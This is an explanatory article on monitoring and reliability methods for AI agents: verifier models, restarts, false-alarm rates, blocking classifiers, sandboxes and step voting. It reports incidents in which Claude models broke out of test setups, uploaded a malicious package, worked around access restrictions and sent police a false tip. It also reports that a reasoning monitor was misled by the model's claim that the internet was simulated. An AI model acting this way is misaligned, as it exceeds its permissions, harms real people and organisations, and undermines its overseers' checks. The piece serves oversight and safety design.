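Rahman and colleagues also trained Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters, to label each step as correct or wrong. About 91% of the steps in its training data were correct, so a model that approved every step would be right about 91% of the time without catching any mistakes. The average of its accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on wrong steps would still be 0.5. The researchers therefore used the product of the two accuracies as the reward, which is zero for a model that approves everything. On runs not used in training, Scout located first mistakes more accurately than the much larger general-purpose models.

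### Choosing among finished runs

Such a verifier can score several runs of the same task so that only the highest-scoring run is kept. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 computer-use tasks with five runs each, choosing with Scout raised the success rate from 81.8% for a single run to 90.2%, a gain of seven or eight tasks. Choosing with Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 84.3%, and choosing with Gemini 3.0 Flash gave 80.9%, slightly worse than a single run.

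Scout's gains on other tasks were smaller. It raised success from 75.6% to 78.0% on software repairs and from 50.1% to 53.2% on analyses of biological data, a field it wasn't trained on. Most of its training runs came from terminal tasks, which may explain the larger gain on Terminal-Bench.

Choosing the best run cannot undo what the other runs did to a live system. Suppose each run has a 0.1% chance of deleting a company's only database. With five runs on the live system, the chance that at least one deletes it is about 0.5%, whichever run the verifier picks. The method is safe only if each run works on its own copy and the company applies just the chosen run's changes to the live system.

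The chosen run could also contain the deletion. Scout learned from the same kind of step labels that marked more than half of the unsafe actions as correct, so a high score from Scout is weak evidence that a run did no damage. A company would need a separate safety check before applying the changes.

### Restarting a run

Restarting a doubtful run avoids the work of finishing it. Extra work aside, a restart is worthwhile when a new run is more likely to succeed than the current one. Restarting helps little on tasks that the model nearly always fails, and in Lee's data the model failed all three attempts in 65% of the model-task pairs.

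For the pairs with mixed results, Lee considered a monitor that would check how closely each run's tools matched the standard list 75% of the way through, then restart the third of runs with the lowest overlap. Lee estimates that this would raise the success rate of the restarted runs from 44.9% to 53.7%.

Lee did not restart any runs but based the estimate on a statistical model of success and tool use. The estimate assumes that unusual tool use causes failures, and that each restarted run would match the standard list as closely as the same model's successful runs on the same task do. A restart without guidance is only a new random draw. Runs in the mixed pairs succeeded about 49% of the time, so plain restarts would probably gain 4 or 5 points.

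If the monitor restarts a third of the runs in the mixed pairs, the average success rate in those pairs rises by about 2.9 points. Only 22.5% of all pairs are mixed, so the gain across the whole benchmark would be about 0.7 points.

A live monitor also couldn't detect when a run is 75% complete, because the run's total length isn't known in advance. It would need several successful runs of the same task to build the list of standard tools, so it would suit a repeated task better than a new one.

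Restarting can also cause harm if the agent has already acted on a real system. If a support agent pays a refund and the monitor then restarts the run, the new run may pay the refund again. The operator has to undo the earlier actions first, or make sure the payment service rejects duplicate refunds.

### False alarms when failures are rare

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when the event is very rare. Suppose one run in 100,000 ends in a catastrophe, and a monitor catches 90% of these runs while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. In a million runs, it would catch 9 of the 10 catastrophes and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

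In general, if a share $\pi$ of runs contains the event, the monitor detects it with probability $d$, and it flags other runs with probability $f$, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)f}$$

Here about 0.09% of alarms are real, or one in 1,100. If a person took ten minutes to review each alarm, finding the nine catastrophes would take about 1,670 hours, or ten months of full-time work. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 9 in a million. Showing that a monitor is that good would take more than 300,000 harmless runs with no alarms.

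The general-purpose judges fall far short of this standard. GPT-5.5 flagged 55% of the clean software runs, or about 550,000 false alarms in a million runs. But the judges checked for any mistake, and a monitor that checked only for catastrophic actions should raise far fewer alarms.

Checking fewer runs can help more than building a better monitor. The next table shows the same monitor in three situations. In the second, only 1% of runs attempt an irreversible action, and the monitor checks only those. The third uses results from the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity test of Claude Mythos 5. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

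| Runs checked | Share with the event | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 runs | 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| The 10,000 runs with an irreversible action | 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 1,000 runs like the institute's | 21% | 188 | 8 | 96% |

A second check on the flagged runs also reduces false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its errors independently, it would leave about 8 true alarms and 100 false ones out of a million runs. Two monitors based on similar models would probably share some errors, so the real improvement would be smaller.

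In an assessment published in September 2026, Anthropic described a search of this kind for cases where Claude had broken into real systems. Automated filters checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about, which took place across seven runs, and no others as serious. About one in 1.3 million flagged transcripts came from these incidents.

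These figures don't give a failure rate for ordinary use. All four incidents happened in cybersecurity tests in which a faulty setup had left the model connected to the internet, and most of the 481 million transcripts came from other kinds of work. In an earlier search, Anthropic looked only at the roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests where it believed the model could have reached the internet. Six of the seven runs were in that group, a rate of about one in 23,500. The risk was concentrated in a small set of situations, much as the risk from a rare token can be at a few positions.

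### Months before anyone noticed

A monitor that finds a harmful run months later can't stop it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes four kinds of behavior by Claude: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal.

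One of the forms was a tip to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached it on July 18 while inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It wrote that it might have seen someone "matching the description" in the area, although the website contained no description of a suspect. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam.

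The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). In response to its own findings, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

Anthropic found one of the four cybersecurity incidents even later, in August. It had happened in January 2026, but the company's first search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access.

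A long delay in detection also gives a fault time to cause more harm. If a company does 10,000 runs a day and one in 100,000 goes badly wrong, it can expect about six more cases in two months. When a new software update or a bad instruction is the cause, early detection could prevent most of those cases.

Anthropic attributes most of the actions in its October report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. A different random draw in sampling might have changed the outcome of a particular run, but Claude would still have this tendency.

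Anthropic suggests that chance affected how one of the cybersecurity incidents ended. An internal research model had broken into other organizations' accounts, but stopped when it recognized that they were real. When Anthropic reran it from points in the transcript, the model continued the attack in most cases. Someone who read only the original transcript might have concluded that the model would reliably stop.

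### Stopping an action before it runs

The software around the model can hold a command until a check approves it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

Anthropic also tested several monitors on its cybersecurity incidents. It reports that its new live monitors catch the behavior reliably, and that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it had studied in depth. Another set, used in its coding product, would have blocked two of the three. Because Anthropic already knew about these incidents, the tests are only limited evidence that the monitors would catch a new kind of attack.

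A different monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the run, would have missed the worst incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository from which programmers install Python software. The model's reasoning included repeated claims that the internet around it was simulated, and the monitor rated the actions harmless on that basis. A monitor that reads the whole trajectory has more evidence than a simple filter, but some of that evidence comes from the agent and may be wrong.

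For actions such as deleting a database, sending a payment or submitting a form, a fixed rule may be safer than a model's judgment. Claude Haiku 4.5 was told not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but its instructions did not rule out all form submissions. Software that blocked every form submission would have stopped the tip, whatever the model had inferred from its instructions. It would also block legitimate submissions, so a company might let a person approve each one.

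A false alarm is much less disruptive when it only pauses one command. In the example with 10,000 irreversible actions, a person would have to review about 109 of them. The other 9,891, including one catastrophic action, would go ahead without delay.

Backups help when a harmful action gets past the checks. If an agent deletes a database that the company can restore, the outcome isn't catastrophic by the definition used here. A backup that fails to restore in 1% of cases, independently of the deletion, would reduce the chance of permanent loss a hundredfold. This only works if the agent doesn't have permission to delete the backup, since a single mistaken clean-up could otherwise remove both copies. Backups also can't undo sending an email or a false tip to the police.

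A *sandbox* is an isolated environment where the agent can act without affecting anything outside. It protects against a wider range of harms than a backup does, including harms nobody thought to monitor, but only if the isolation works. The four cybersecurity incidents all began with an environment that Anthropic wrongly believed was cut off from the internet. In a later review, the company found other faulty setups that its models had used, though none had led to a break-in outside the sandbox.

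### Voting on every step

Voting can correct an unlucky draw before the agent acts on it. Several copies of the model propose the next step, and the software carries out only the winning proposal. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) is the most ambitious demonstration so far.

The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, moves. Each call to the model received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned only the next move and the resulting position, so the model never had to read a long record of its own work.

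The software sampled answers until one had three more votes than any other. With GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason before answering, this system completed every move without an error.

The error rate of such a vote follows from a short argument. Suppose each vote is right with probability $p$ and there is only one wrong option. Voting stops when one option leads by $k$ votes. Take any sequence of votes in which the wrong option wins, and swap every right vote with a wrong one. In the swapped sequence, the right option wins. The original sequence has $k$ more wrong votes than right ones, so its probability is $\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k$ times that of the swapped one. This ratio is the same for every such pair, so it is also the ratio of the total probabilities:

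$$\frac{P(\text{wrong wins})}{P(\text{right wins})} = \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k$$

The two probabilities add up to 1, which gives

$$P(\text{wrong wins}) = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^k}$$

If each vote is correct 99% of the time, $p/(1-p)$ is 99. Requiring a lead of three votes then gives an error rate of $1/(1+99^3)$, or one in 970,300, for each step. A run of a million steps would contain 1.03 wrong decisions on average, and the chance of having none is $e^{-1.03}$, or about 36%. Each extra vote in the required lead makes errors about 99 times rarer.

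| Required lead, $k$ | Average votes per step | Expected wrong steps in a million | Chance of a million correct steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 10,000 | Practically 0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 102 | Practically 0 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 1.03 | 36% |
| 4 | 4.1 | 0.01 | 99% |

Raising the lead from three to four takes about one more vote per step and makes a run that would probably fail almost certain to succeed. A lead of three was enough for Meyerson and colleagues because their model made far fewer errors than this, roughly one in 1,000 answers of normal length.

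Each vote has to cover a small piece of work. If a vote covered 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy per move, a copy would get all of them right only about once in 23,000 attempts, and two copies would hardly ever agree. Meyerson and colleagues show that the computation needed grows exponentially with the number of steps per vote.

### When the copies share a mistake

The calculation assumes that each vote has a 99% chance of being right at every step, independently of the other votes. An average accuracy of 99% isn't enough. Suppose that at one of the million steps, the wrong move has a 60% chance of winning each vote. With a required lead of three, the wrong move wins that step 77% of the time, so the chance of a perfect run is at most 23%. With a lead of four, it wins 84% of the time. Requiring a larger lead makes the most probable answer more likely to win even when it is wrong, as greedy decoding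 does with tokens.

Meyerson and colleagues tested whether errors were independent. In two trials on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, no step went wrong both times. But in the full run, some steps were unusually hard for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting.

Discarding long or badly formatted answers and asking again made it less common for two votes to be wrong on the same step. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, and badly formatted answers often came with confused reasoning. When Meyerson and colleagues allowed long answers and repaired the formatting, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than independent errors would explain. They also suggest rewording the prompt or using different models for different votes, but they used neither method in the million-step run.

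The puzzle suits voting unusually well because the researchers supplied the strategy, every position has one correct next move under it, and software can compare two answers exactly. An agent investigating a software fault may have several good next steps, so two copies could propose different but equally useful searches. Voting also can't help if all the copies follow a bad plan. Meyerson and colleagues report promising early results from a version that votes on how to divide up a task, but they tested it only on multiplying large numbers.

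An agent could reserve voting for irreversible actions, where the cost of extra model calls is small compared with the possible damage. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of proposing to delete the only copy of a database, and the software carries out the deletion only if two more copies of the agent, run from the same starting point, also propose it. If the risk comes entirely from random sampling and the three samples are independent, the chance of a deletion falls to one in a billion. Voting gives little protection when an ambiguous instruction makes every copy likely to propose the deletion.
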